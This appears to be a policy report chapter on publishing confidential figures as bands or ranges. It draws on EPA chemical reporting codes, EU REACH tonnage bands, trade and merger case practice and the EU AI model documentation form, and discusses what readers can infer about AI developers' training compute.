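Suppose four developers each report the training compute of their largest model in a tenfold band. One reports between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and the other three report between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. An agency also publishes their exact total, 6 × 10²⁶. The three smaller runs must add up to between 0.3 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶, so the largest used between 3 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶.

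| What a reader knows | Possible size of the largest run | Uncertainty removed from the band |
|---|---|---|
| The bands | 1 to 10 × 10²⁶ | none |
| The bands and the total | 3 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 72% |
| Also one smaller run, 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 to 5 × 10²⁶ | 81% |
| Also a second smaller run, 0.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 to 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 91% |

The third row shows what a rival that knows its own figure can work out. In the fourth row, another company has voluntarily published its figure, which reveals more about the largest developer's figure even though that developer disclosed nothing. A reader who has only the bands and the total can't narrow the three smaller developers' bands at all. The total mainly exposes the largest developer because that developer accounts for most of it, which is likely when bands increase by a factor of ten.

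Reporting the total as a band would have prevented this. If the agency had reported only that the total was between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, the largest run could still have been anywhere from 1 × 10²⁶ to 9.7 × 10²⁶. A rule like the bureau's minimum of three establishments would not have helped, because the table covers four developers.

Repeated publication creates another risk. If an agency publishes a running total of all compute used for training, and only one company trains a model between two editions, subtracting the earlier total from the later one gives that company's exact figure. Readers can also narrow the ranges in a single company's report if its entries are linked by arithmetic, as parameters, tokens and compute are in the EU's documentation form for AI models.

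An agency can test for this before it publishes. It can use the same kind of linear program as Eckert and colleagues, but solve for the smallest and largest value each company's figure could take instead of the values nearest the midpoints. To see what each rival could work out, it should then repeat the calculation with that rival's own figure filled in.

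## Bands in chemical reporting

In the employment statistics, the Census Bureau collected exact counts and made them less precise only for publication. Chemical regulators sometimes let companies report only a band, so nobody in government sees the exact figure, as with chemicals in storage and small releases of pollution. They collect an exact figure for the amount of a chemical that a company makes, which may be a trade secret, and publish a band. How much precision is enough depends on who has to act on the number, such as a fire crew, a family living near the plant or an official deciding which safety tests to require.

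### Chemicals in storage

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires US companies to tell emergency services which hazardous chemicals they store. By March 1 each year, a site must report to a state commission, a local planning committee and the fire department. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes two forms for these reports. Every state requires at least the information on the more detailed form, Tier II, which covers each chemical separately. According to EPA's *Regulatory Overview and Instructions for the Tier I Form* (2026), most chemicals become reportable when a site holds 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) at any one time. For substances that EPA lists as extremely hazardous, the threshold is 500 pounds or less.

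The company reports the largest amount on site during the year and the average daily amount, both as codes. The online edition of the federal regulations, in eCFR's *What codes are used to report Tier I and Tier II inventory* (2012), lists thirteen of them:

| Code | Pounds | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 to 99 | no fixed ratio |
| 02 | 100 to 499 | 5 |
| 03 | 500 to 999 | 2 |
| 04 | 1,000 to 4,999 | 5 |
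| 05 | 5,000 to 9,999 | 2 |
| 06 | 10,000 to 24,999 | 2.5 |
| 07 | 25,000 to 49,999 | 2 |
| 08 | 50,000 to 74,999 | 1.5 |
| 09 | 75,000 to 99,999 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 100,000 to 499,999 | 5 |
| 11 | 500,000 to 999,999 | 2 |
| 12 | 1,000,000 to 9,999,999 | 10 |
| 13 | 10,000,000 or more | no upper limit |

The uneven band widths fit the reporting thresholds fairly well. Both 500 and 10,000 pounds are band edges, and four of the bands lie between 10,000 and 100,000 pounds, just above the point at which most chemicals become reportable. Before 2012, each band from 100 pounds up to 10 million covered a factor of ten, like the compute bands discussed earlier. EPA then split most of these bands and merged the five above 10 million pounds into one. An emergency plan for 10 million pounds of a chemical probably doesn't change much at 50 million, so planners lose little from an open-ended top band.

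EPA concedes in its guidance that the actual amount would be most useful to local planners, but it requires only ranges because the Act allows companies to report in ranges. The regulations let state and local bodies demand exact amounts or set their own ranges, provided that these are no broader than the federal ones.

The form requires more precision about location than about quantity. A company must give the site's latitude and longitude and say which building or tank field holds the chemical. A fire crew can work with a rough quantity, but could go to the wrong tank if the location were imprecise.

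A planner can also learn more from two banded figures together than from either one alone. In EPA's worked example, a gas pipeline office stores up to 80,000 pounds of paint but 5,000 pounds on an average day, and it has paint on site only 27 days a year. The office reports these amounts as codes 09 and 05. From the codes alone, the fire department can tell that the peak is at least 7.5 times the average, and so has reason to ask when deliveries arrive.

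The same office holds up to 60,000 pounds of gasoline and 84,000 pounds of diesel, which are reported as codes 08 and 09. Adding the limits of those codes gives a combined maximum between 125,000 and 174,998 pounds. If the company reported only the sum, 144,000 pounds, it would use code 10, which covers 100,000 to 499,999 pounds. Banding each item and then adding gives the planner a much better estimate than banding the total, but it also reveals more about each item.

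A code's usefulness depends on the rule for counting the quantity it represents. In an EPA example, a company with 100 pounds of a solution of 5% chlorine in water may report either 5 pounds of chlorine or 100 pounds of the mixture, and the two amounts fall in different bands. Narrower bands would not help, because the two permitted answers differ by a factor of twenty. Reports of training compute have the same weakness as long as regulators don't specify how to count it.

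### More hazard categories, the same quantity bands

Companies must also use a qualitative tier to report what kind of danger each chemical poses. In 1987 EPA condensed 23 hazards from workplace safety rules into five categories, such as "fire" and "sudden release of pressure". In 2016 it replaced these with 24 finer categories. EPA's *Technical Amendments to the EPCRA Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting Requirements* (2025) would have replaced those with 112, while making only a minor wording change to the section on quantity codes.

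EPA issued the November 2025 amendment without a prior proposal because it expected no objections. It received one and withdrew the amendment on January 9, 2026, as EPA's *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (Non-Section 313) Regulations and Amendments* records. It then completed a new version through the ordinary procedure. According to the National Law Review, the final rule took effect on August 21, 2026, and companies must use the new categories from January 1, 2028. Sidley's *EPA + OSHA* (2026) explains that EPA had proposed December 1, 2027, but added a month so that states, local committees and software vendors could update their systems. The instructions for the new forms list 118 categories, but the Tier II form that EPA (2026) prepared for 2027 keeps the same thirteen quantity codes.

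Over nearly forty years, the number of hazard categories has risen from five to 118, while the number of quantity bands has barely changed. EPA's reasoning in the 2025 amendment explains why. The workplace rules had begun to put all aerosols in one class, which would have given highly flammable paints and non-refillable fire extinguishers the same label, even though firefighters need to treat them in opposite ways. By contrast, firefighters would probably handle 60,000 pounds of gasoline much as they would handle 70,000.

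Finer categories were also easy to report. Suppliers already classify their chemicals on a safety data sheet, so a company can copy the category onto the form. Under the old rules, it had to translate the detailed category into a broader one. EPA expected the change to save companies money overall. Broader categories therefore don't always reduce a company's paperwork, and an AI developer that already has an exact figure may find a band no easier to report.

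### Small releases of pollution

The same Act created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the chemicals that industrial sites release into air, water and land. Each site files a yearly report, called Form R, on each listed chemical, and EPA publishes the results under the site's name. The readers are neighbours, journalists and researchers as well as officials.

For a release of less than 1,000 pounds, a site may report a letter that stands for a band instead of a number. To total the releases, EPA converts each letter into a figure near the middle of its band.

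| Code | Release in pounds | Figure EPA uses | If the true release is at the bottom | If it is at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 10 | 5 | 5 times too high | half the true figure |
| B | 11 to 499 | 250 | 23 times too high | half the true figure |
| C | 500 to 999 | 750 | 1.5 times too high | three-quarters of the true figure |

Code B is the biggest problem, because its upper limit is 45 times its lower limit. The errors may not cancel out. Suppose small releases are more common than large ones, so that there are as many between 20 and 40 pounds as between 200 and 400. The average release in code B would then be about 128 pounds, and EPA's figure of 250 would be nearly twice that. The average for code C would be about 721 pounds, so 750 would be only 4% too high. Midpoints caused the same problem in the county employment data.

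The codes hardly affect the national total, since one release of a million pounds weighs as much as 4,000 releases in code B, counted at 250 pounds each. They matter a good deal to someone following a single plant. If the plant cuts a release from 490 pounds to 20, a 96% reduction, the published figure stays at 250. If it cuts a release from 505 pounds to 495, a 2% reduction, the published figure falls from 750 to 250. A reader who doesn't know about the codes would think the second reduction was the larger one.

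EPA does not let sites use the letter range codes for dioxins or other persistent bioaccumulative toxics (EPA, 2019), a group that includes mercury and lead. These chemicals break down slowly and build up in living things, so a small release this year adds to what is left of earlier ones.

The ban makes more sense given that EPA's *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals* (1999) lowered the reporting thresholds for these substances. A site normally has to report a chemical if it makes or processes 25,000 pounds in a year, or uses 10,000 pounds in some other way. For the persistent toxics the threshold is 100 pounds, or 10 pounds for the most persistent, and for dioxins a tenth of a gram. A plant that handles 12 pounds of mercury in a year can't release more than 12 pounds. Most releases from such plants would fall in codes A and B, so the codes would have obscured nearly all the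 information that EPA had lowered the thresholds to collect.

Dioxins are an extreme case. Sites report them in grams, and code A begins at one pound (454 grams), more than 4,500 times the amount that requires a site to report. In 2023 EPA also put PFAS, or "forever chemicals", under the stricter rules, including the limits on range codes.

The letters spare a company from having to estimate small quantities closely. When readers need to know about a small quantity, EPA requires the company to make that estimate. The letters have little to do with secrecy, because a company may always give an exact number and its name is on the report either way.

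### Production volumes and safety tests

A company has a reason to hide how much of a chemical it makes, because a competitor can use the figure to work out the company's market share, whether it is expanding and whether a new plant is running.

Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance in a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The company gives ECHA its tonnage figure, and the band that figure falls in determines how much the company must find out about the substance's dangers. Each higher band adds to the requirements of the bands below it.

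| Tonnes per year | What the company must add |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Basic physical data and simple tests, such as whether the substance causes mutations in bacteria or is poisonous to water fleas |
| 10 to 100 | Short-term animal studies, including one of 28 days, and a report on how to use the substance safely |
| 100 to 1,000 | Longer studies, including one of 90 days and one on harm to unborn offspring, usually after ECHA has approved a testing plan |
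| Over 1,000 | Further studies of reproduction and development, and in some cases of cancer |

There are exceptions, and a company can often use existing data in place of a new test. The general idea is that a substance in wide use should meet a higher standard of evidence because it can reach more people. REACH uses tonnage much as the EU AI Act uses training compute, as an early sign of how much scrutiny a substance or model needs.

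Companies in the same tonnage band have the same basic duties, so one making 150 tonnes faces the same list of studies as one making 900. Crossing into a higher band adds substantial and expensive duties, which gives companies an incentive to stay just below an edge, for example at 99 tonnes rather than 101. This is one reason ECHA needs the exact figure to check the band.

The public sees less. Article 119 of REACH requires ECHA to publish the total tonnage band for each substance, using the same four bands. The total covers every company that registered the substance, so it doesn't normally show how much any one of them makes. A company can ask ECHA to withhold even the band if it can justify why publication might harm its commercial interests. For large-volume substances, ECHA now goes beyond the wording of the law by dividing the open-ended top band into tenfold steps, such as 1,000 to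 10,000 tonnes.

Suppose three companies make a substance, and one of them makes 80 tonnes a year. If ECHA publishes the total as a band of 100 to 1,000 tonnes, that company knows only that its market share is between 8% and 80%. If ECHA published an exact total of 240 tonnes, the company would know its share was a third.

### The fight over exact tonnages

Campaigners tested these limits in court. In December 2010 the International Chemical Secretariat (ChemSec), a Swedish group, asked ECHA for information on 356 substances, 311 of which it described as causing cancer, genetic mutations or harm to reproduction. ECHA refused most of the request in March 2011, and ChemSec sued together with ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers. The EU General Court ruled on the case in *ClientEarth v European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)* (2015).

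| What ChemSec asked for | Why ECHA refused | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Names of makers and importers | They could reveal links with customers, and ECHA was reviewing its policy | ECHA had since published 6,611 company names. The court annulled the refusal for information still unpublished |
| Exact tonnages | They would reveal market shares to competitors | ECHA was right to refuse |
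| Total tonnage bands, if it could not have exact figures | ECHA had not worked them out yet | ECHA was right to refuse, because it did not hold the information |

REACH contains a presumption that disclosing a precise tonnage harms the company's commercial interests, so ECHA didn't have to prove harm for each of the 356 substances. ChemSec and ClientEarth had to give specific reasons why the presumption was wrong or why the public interest outweighed the harm. They argued that people should know how much of these substances was on the market, and that this would increase the pressure to replace them with safer ones. The court found this too general and said they had not explained why the published total tonnage band would be insufficient.

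The question was fair, but there is a better answer than the one the court received. Knowing that the total is 240 tonnes rather than "100 to 1,000" is little help in deciding whether to worry about a substance, but exact totals are very useful for checking whether industry is phasing it out. Use could fall from 900 tonnes to 110, a drop of 88%, without the band changing.

ChemSec and ClientEarth also argued that tonnage counts as information about emissions into the environment, because a substance on the market will end up there sooner or later. Under EU law, such information must be disclosed even if disclosure hurts a company. The EU General Court disagreed with the campaigners, holding that an emission has to be an actual release and that making or selling a substance creates only a risk of one. Factories use up some substances entirely in making others, and those substances never reach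 the environment if all goes as intended.

Critics didn't accept the distinction. EU Reporter's *EU judges side with chemicals agency over toxics secrecy* said the case was about toxics "being pumped into the environment", and accused the industry of hiding its effects on people. The complaint has some force, since tonnage may be the best available evidence of a substance's releases when nobody measures them. But that evidence is indirect, and a tonnage band provides most of it.

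Publishing a total band was also harder than it sounds. ECHA sent ChemSec a table of the bands in individual companies' files but warned that it couldn't guarantee their accuracy. Such bands can't always be added to give a single band. Three companies that each make 10 to 100 tonnes, for example, make between 30 and 300 tonnes in total, which could fall in either of two bands. ECHA settled on a method in April 2012, began publishing the totals in June and corrected the method in July. An agency that wants to publish banded totals needs the exact figures behind them, or at least a rule for totals that could fall in more than one band.

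### Ranges for US production

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, sites that make or import 25,000 pounds or more of a chemical in a year generally have to report their volumes to EPA, which collects the figures every four years. A company can claim its own volume as confidential, and usually doesn't have to justify the claim. That protection doesn't cover general information about volumes, so EPA can publish an exact national total, or a range if the exact total would reveal a company's confidential figure.

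The EU normally publishes bands, while the US uses them as a fallback. If twenty companies make a chemical, an exact total doesn't reveal any one company's output, and a researcher can use it to follow the market from year to year. If only two companies make it, each could subtract its own output from an exact total to find the other's, so EPA can publish a range instead. One range it has used is 1 million to just under 20 million pounds. From that, a company that makes 3 million pounds can tell only that its rival makes less than 17 million.

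The American approach keeps more information, but the choice to publish a range may itself reveal something. When EPA publishes exact totals for some chemicals and a range for another, a reader can suspect that few companies make that one. The EU's uniform bands avoid this because ECHA also uses them for chemicals that many companies make. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI, so the American rule would nearly always call for a range, and a regulator would gain little from judging each total separately.

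### When a small difference matters

Most of these rules reflect how precise the figures need to be for their regulatory use. EPA accepts bands for storage codes, which are mostly adequate for a fire crew. The REACH bands are adequate for deciding which studies to require, because the law requires the same studies for every tonnage in a band. EPA does not accept bands for mercury, where a few pounds can be critical and a band of 11 to 499 pounds would be too wide.

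Regulators also use bands for reasons other than usefulness. EPA thinks exact storage figures would help planners more, but it accepts bands because Congress wrote them into the Act. ECHA withholds exact tonnages because of how competitors would use them, even though some members of the public could use them well. These compromises are tolerable because someone can usually get the exact figure. Local emergency bodies can demand exact amounts in advance. ECHA holds exact tonnages, and REACH allows it to disclose them when urgent action is essential to protect health, safety or the environment.

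An AI regulator could copy both arrangements. It might routinely accept a tenfold compute band but keep the right to ask for a narrower band or the exact figure whenever a run comes close to a threshold.

The EU court's distinction between making a substance and releasing it also applies to AI, though only by analogy. Training compute resembles tonnage because it describes what a developer has made. A higher figure may mean that more could go wrong, but it doesn't show that anything has. A serious incident is more like a release. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, officials need to know exactly what happened and how many systems it affected. A band such as "11 to 499" would be as unhelpful there as it is for reporting mercury releases.

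## Public ranges for confidential figures in trade and merger cases

Chemical regulators can keep an exact tonnage to themselves and give everyone else a band. Agencies deciding trade or merger cases can't always do this, because the companies that would gain most from seeing a confidential figure are often parties to the case and need to answer the evidence. Trade and competition authorities therefore publish a rough version of the figure, and some also show the exact one to a party's lawyers but not to the party itself.

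### Evidence that belongs to a competitor

A company dumps a product when it exports it for less than its normal value, which is usually the price in its home market. If this harms producers in the importing country, that country's government can impose a duty to offset the difference. Officials need the exporter's prices and costs to calculate the duty, and the domestic producers' sales and profits to judge the harm. The exporter and the domestic producers compete with each other, but neither can argue its case properly without knowing something about the other's figures.

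In its *Executive Summary of the Third Participant Submission of the United States* (2015), the Office of the US Trade Representative accepts that parties must have a full opportunity to see relevant information and defend their interests, and that dumping cases can't function unless officials protect confidential information.

### What a public summary must contain

The common test comes from Article 6.5.1 of the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *Anti-Dumping Agreement* (1994). A company that submits confidential information must also supply a summary for the other parties, with enough detail for a "reasonable understanding" of the information's substance. In exceptional circumstances, the company may say that it can't summarise the information, but it must explain why. The article sets no standard for how close a summarised number must be to the true one.

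eCFR's *Establishing business proprietary treatment of information* gives the US rules in force in July 2026. Under these rules, a public summary of confidential numerical data is generally adequate if the company groups the data, turns them into indices or gives figures within 10% of the true ones. The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) had the same wording.

Suppose a steelmaker's costs over three years were $500, $540 and $600 a tonne. Indexed to the first year, they become 100, 108 and 120. A competitor can see that costs rose by a fifth but not what they were. If it finds out the true cost for any one year, though, it can calculate the other two. If the steelmaker instead publishes a figure within 10% of the true cost, such as $550 for the second year, the competitor knows that the true cost was between $500 and $611.

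A public figure within 10% of the true one is precise enough for following an argument, but often too rough for checking the result. Suppose an exporter's public version gives a home price of 110 and an export price of 100, so that the home price appears 10% higher. The true home price could be anywhere from 100 to 122, and the export price anywhere from 91 to 111. The home price might therefore be 34% above the export price, or 10% below it, in which case there was no dumping.

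The US rules also give companies reasons to prepare the public version carefully. A company must bracket each confidential item and explain why it deserves protection. It must file the public version by the same deadline as the confidential one, or one business day later under a special procedure. After that, officials treat anything outside the brackets as public. If they reject a submission because it doesn't meet the rules, they ignore it unless the company responds within two business days, for instance by correcting it.

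### Exact figures for the lawyers

The other side still has to check the calculation, so the US Department of Commerce, which runs these investigations, lets a party's representatives see the exact figures under an administrative protective order. The representatives, usually outside lawyers and the consultants who work with them, may use the figures to argue the case but may not pass them on to their client. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public, business proprietary, privileged, and classified information* (2024) allows only these "authorized applicants" to see business secrets, and allows nobody to see privileged or classified information, even under an order.

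A company can ask to keep some business information from the lawyers too, by putting it in double brackets. It must show a "clear and compelling need" for this, except for customer names in an investigation. So the same submission may contain public figures, figures for the lawyers and a few items for officials alone.

This arrangement gives each side lawyers who have the exact numbers and a strong motive to find mistakes in them. Its weakness is that the lawyers can't ask their client about those numbers. A steel executive might notice at once that a rival's reported energy cost was implausible, but the lawyer can't show it to the executive.

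The European Commission has guidelines for data rooms, a similar channel in its competition cases that lets a party's outside advisers examine confidential data under restrictions.

### Summaries that failed the test

Governments have lost cases over the WTO test, even though it sounds lenient. One case concerned EU duties on screws, bolts and other fasteners from China. Agrati, a European producer, had supplied confidential information without a summary and given only a brief reason for omitting one. The WTO panel, quoted in IELP Blog's *Non-Confidential Summaries in Anti-Dumping Investigations* (2010), held that officials must make sure such reasons are appropriate, and it found no evidence that the European Commission had considered Agrati's.

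The EU lost on a related point when a later panel examined whether it had complied with the ruling. The disputed information came from Pooja Forge, an Indian producer whose prices the EU had used as a benchmark. According to USTR, the panel found that the European Commission had not objectively assessed whether the information was confidential by nature or should be protected for another good reason. The US argued on appeal that the panel had misinterpreted the rule, but the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the finding in 2016.

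In a dispute over Chinese duties on American electrical steel, the United States challenged several of the summaries, and the panel found all of them inadequate, according to the legal news service Mondaq. The panel accepted that China could rely on other available facts because the companies had withheld information it needed, but it rejected China's worst-case assumption that subsidies had reached 100% of the companies' sales.

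### Market shares in square brackets

The most important figure in a merger case is often a market share. The European Commission needs exact shares to judge whether a merged company would be too powerful, and it then publishes its reasons. Competitors read these closely, and some have given evidence in the case.

The European Commission's *EU Competition Law Rules Applicable to Merger Control* (2014) gives standard ranges for market shares. The first two are below 5% and 5% to 10%, and the rest each cover ten percentage points, up to 100%. Companies must propose a public version of the decision within seven days, using these ranges. Other business secrets are replaced with empty brackets.

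Bands of equal width work better for market shares than for training compute because shares can't exceed 100%. But a band can still include values on both sides of an important threshold. EU merger rules treat a combined share of 25% or less as a sign that a merger is probably harmless, so a reader who sees only "[20-30]%" can't tell which side of that threshold the companies are on.

The Competition Council of Moldova's *Tabel de concordanță* (2016) reproduces the English text of the Commission's guidance on public versions beside Moldova's own rules. Under that guidance, a market share can be a business secret, but the fact that it is above or below a certain level normally is not. The Commission can therefore print "[20-30]%" and add that the share is below 25%. Readers then know which side of the legal threshold the share is on, but the exact figure could still be anywhere within a range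 of five percentage points.

In a decision on AI hardware in December 2019, the European Commission approved the chip company NVIDIA's purchase of Mellanox, which made networking equipment for data centres. AMD, NVIDIA's only existing competitor in data-centre graphics chips, and Intel had told the Commission that the deal might shut them out of that market. The published decision gave NVIDIA's and AMD's market shares as ranges. Because they were the only two suppliers, a reader could subtract one company's range from 100% to narrow the other's.

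| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, as published | 90–100% | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| AMD, as published | 0–5% | 0–5% | 5–10% |
| NVIDIA, after subtracting AMD's range | 95–100% | 95–100% | 90–95% |

NVIDIA's published range never changed, but AMD's shows that NVIDIA's share had dropped to 95% or less by 2018. AMD knew its own sales, so it could also work out limits on NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's range alone showed that NVIDIA's sales were at least nine times AMD's by value, and AMD's range showed that they were no more than 19 times AMD's.

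The same decision gave ranges for seven suppliers of fast network cards, including 60–70% for Mellanox in 2018. The suppliers' actual shares must also add up to 100%, but the ranges are wide enough that subtraction doesn't narrow any of them. The standard bands protect companies much better in a market with seven suppliers than in one with two.

Many readers don't need a figure more precise than a range. For example, the Dutch research group SOMO criticises NVIDIA's power over AI and puts the company's share of the data-centre chip market at "more than 80-90 per cent", but SOMO's argument would be the same if the share were 84% or 94%.

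Replacing a figure with empty brackets causes readers more trouble than giving a wide range. NVIDIA had argued that a supplier could switch networking technologies for less than a certain sum and in about a certain number of years. The public decision omits both numbers, but reports competitors' replies that launching a rival to Mellanox's fastest system would take at least three years and cost significantly more than NVIDIA's estimate. Readers can see that the two sides disagreed, but not by how much.

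### The same rules for a training run

The US allowance of 10% would be far too precise for training compute. Suppose the developer of the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP run publishes a figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and says it is within 10% of the truth. Rivals can then work out that the run used between 2.3 and 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This removes 91% of the uncertainty for the rival whose own estimate spanned a factor of ten, and 82% for the better-informed rival, whose estimate spanned a factor of three. Rounding to one significant figure removed 78% and 54%, respectively.

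A rival that knows the parameter count could also narrow the amount of training data to between 9.5 and 11.6 trillion tokens. The rule would require more precision than the usual methods of estimating compute can give.

The rule probably does less harm in a steel case because competing steelmakers buy similar materials and sell to many of the same customers, so they may already know each other's costs fairly well. AI developers' estimates of each other's training runs can be off by a factor of two or more, so they would learn much more from a figure within 10%.

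An index can reveal a confidential figure if the base figure is public. Suppose a developer has published 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one model and says only that its next model used four times as much compute. Anyone could then calculate the exact figure for the new model. Even if the earlier figure were secret, the index would show how fast the developer was scaling up, which could interest a rival as much as the amount of compute itself.

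The "reasonable understanding" test is more useful for AI than either of these, because it depends on what a reader can do with the public version. Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If it publishes the result as an empty pair of brackets, readers learn nothing about how the model did. If it says the score was below its own danger threshold, they learn the conclusion but can't question it. If it gives the threshold and a range for the score, an outside biologist can argue that the threshold is too high or that the score is uncomfortably close to it.

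In trade cases, an opposing party can help enforce the test by complaining that a summary is inadequate, and governments have taken such complaints to the WTO. No opposing party has a similar right over a safety report, so a regulator would have to take the initiative to check the developer's reasons for withholding information. The fasteners case shows that an authority may fail to check such reasons even when a treaty requires it.

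AI reporting could also adapt the trade-case practice of showing confidential figures to the other side's lawyers. Independent evaluators might see the exact compute figure and the full test results, then say publicly whether the developer's band and conclusions were right. They would lack a trade lawyer's motive to prove the other side wrong, but a regulator could partly make up for this by choosing the evaluators itself, so that they didn't depend on the developer for work.

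Secrecy would be harder to maintain for AI developers' information than in a steel case. A lawyer who learns a steelmaker's costs is unlikely to run a steel mill later, but the people best able to judge a training run are AI researchers, who may later work for a competitor and can't forget what they have seen. This is a reason to keep some details from evaluators too, as double brackets do in US trade cases. An evaluator can check that a compute figure is in the right band without learning exactly how the developer selected its training data.

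Secrets also go out of date. The Commission's merger guidance notes that the EU General Court has considered five years enough for information to stop being a business secret, unless the company can show that it is still essential to its commercial position. If frontier training compute doubles every six months, the largest runs become 16 times bigger in two years and about a thousand times bigger in five. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept a band at first and require the exact figure well before five years have passed.

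## The EU model documentation form and its precision for each reader

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for AI models document each model in detail, usually on a standard form, and the precision of some entries depends on who reads them. The EU's AI Office can see training compute to two significant figures. A national authority sees only the order of magnitude, and a company building a product on the model sees no compute figure. US trade cases have a similar arrangement, in which lawyers see a rival company's exact figures while everyone else gets a rough version.

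The form gives different readers the same fact at different levels of detail. This should let each reader do its job while few people hold the exact figures. But national authorities, who receive bands, can work out much of the missing detail from other entries on the form.

### Who gets the form, and when

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to do this. Its transparency chapter, written by a working group that Oliver and Bommasani led, ends with the Model Documentation Form. A developer that signs the code must have all the information listed in the form ready when it puts a model on the EU market. It must then keep that information up to date and store old versions of it until ten years after the model's release there. Open-source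 models are mostly exempt, unless they count as posing "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models.

The form has three kinds of reader. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises model developers. National competent authorities supervise AI products in each member state. Downstream providers are companies that build the model into their own AI systems.

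Developers must give downstream providers the part of the form meant for them without waiting for a request, and must normally answer further questions within 14 days. Officials get information only if the AI Office requests it, for its own work or on behalf of a national authority, so they might never read a completed form. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the entries strictly necessary for the task.

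Article 78 of the Act requires anyone who receives the information to keep it confidential, including trade secrets and other business information, and to protect it against cyberattacks. This duty probably reassures developers more when they share information with officials than with downstream providers, some of which compete with them.

### The same facts for three readers

The main numerical entries differ by reader as follows. The numbers of significant figures are minimums.

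| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Two figures | One of eight bands | One of eight bands |
| Size of training data | Two figures | One figure | Nothing |
| Training compute | Two figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, to one figure | One of four bands | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Two figures | Two figures | Nothing |
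| Compute for a sample task after training | Two figures | Two figures | Nothing |

The parameter bands have edges at 500 million, 5 billion, 15 billion, 50 billion, 100 billion, 500 billion and 1 trillion. Between 500 million and 1 trillion, the top of each band is two to ten times the bottom. The last band has no upper limit, so a model with 1.1 trillion parameters falls in the same band as one with 10 trillion.

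The one parameter count that matters in the Act's reasoning is a billion, which its recitals treat as a sign that a model is general-purpose. None of these edges falls there, because a billion is inside the band from 500 million to 5 billion. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) discuss eight small models, all in this band. Their training compute runs from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, on both sides of the Commission's 10²³ line for general-purpose models. One model with 3.8 billion parameters used less compute than another with 600 million, because the smaller model trained on 11 times as much data. A downstream provider can therefore infer very little about a model's compute from the band, which helps keep that figure secret.

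A downstream provider loses little by this, because other parts of the form contain more practical information. The developer must tell the provider the maximum size of inputs and outputs, the hardware and software the model needs, its permitted or intended uses, and the types and sources of its training data.

The AI Office has enough detail to check the developer's compute figure. The developer must report chip-days separately for each type of chip, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. Suppose the developer of the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP run reports 6 × 10⁵ chip-days on Nvidia H100s. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission's worked example assumes that chips run at half their peak. This gives 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the reported figure. A national authority that knows only that training took "1–3 months" can't make this check, because it doesn't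 know how many chips the developer used.

### What changed between March and July 2025

Most of these differences were late additions. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, March 2025) required developers to record compute and data size to two significant figures and training time in days. Only the parameter count also had a coarser form, with the same eight bands as in the final text. The final text, from July, kept the precise entries for the AI Office and added coarser versions of them for national authorities.

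Other parts of the form became less demanding too. The March form required developers of systemic-risk models to add a detailed description of the model's architecture and sections on evaluation and adversarial testing. The July form has none of these, and the code's safety and security chapter covers the extra documentation. The ten-year record-keeping period now starts when the model reaches the market instead of when the developer withdraws it.

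The introductory note and the recitals of the final chapter don't explain why national authorities get rougher figures. The most likely reason is the rule that officials may ask only for what they strictly need. National authorities would use the form mainly to check high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, when one company has built the system on another company's model. They probably don't need to know whether training took 2.4 or 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that. Confidentiality may be another reason, since the EU has one AI Office but 27 member states, and an exact figure is more likely to leak when more authorities hold it.

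Political pressure is a third possible explanation for the bands. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, described months of negotiations, a missed deadline in May and companies' complaints that the EU's digital rules were too burdensome. But the bands don't reduce that burden, because a developer has to prepare the precise figures for the AI Office anyway and each band is one more entry to fill in.

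### Which way to round an order of magnitude

Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, national authorities receive a figure for training compute "up to its order of magnitude", for example 10²⁴ FLOP. The form doesn't say how to round, which matters near 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

| Actual training compute | Rounded down | Rounded to the nearest power of ten |
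|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |

If developers round to the nearest power of ten, the first two runs look the same, although only the second is above the line. If they round down, "10²⁵" always means between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the reader knows which side of the line the run is on. Rounding up would also distinguish the two runs, but a run of 4 × 10²⁴ would then appear as 10²⁵ and seem to have reached the line. Rounding down is the simplest rule, since the developer copies the power of ten from its exact figure. The AI Office could specify the rounding rule in one sentence of the instructions.

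Rounding down works only while the threshold is a power of ten. The Commission can adjust the threshold, and if it chose 3 × 10²⁵, the entry "10²⁵" would again cover runs both above and below it.

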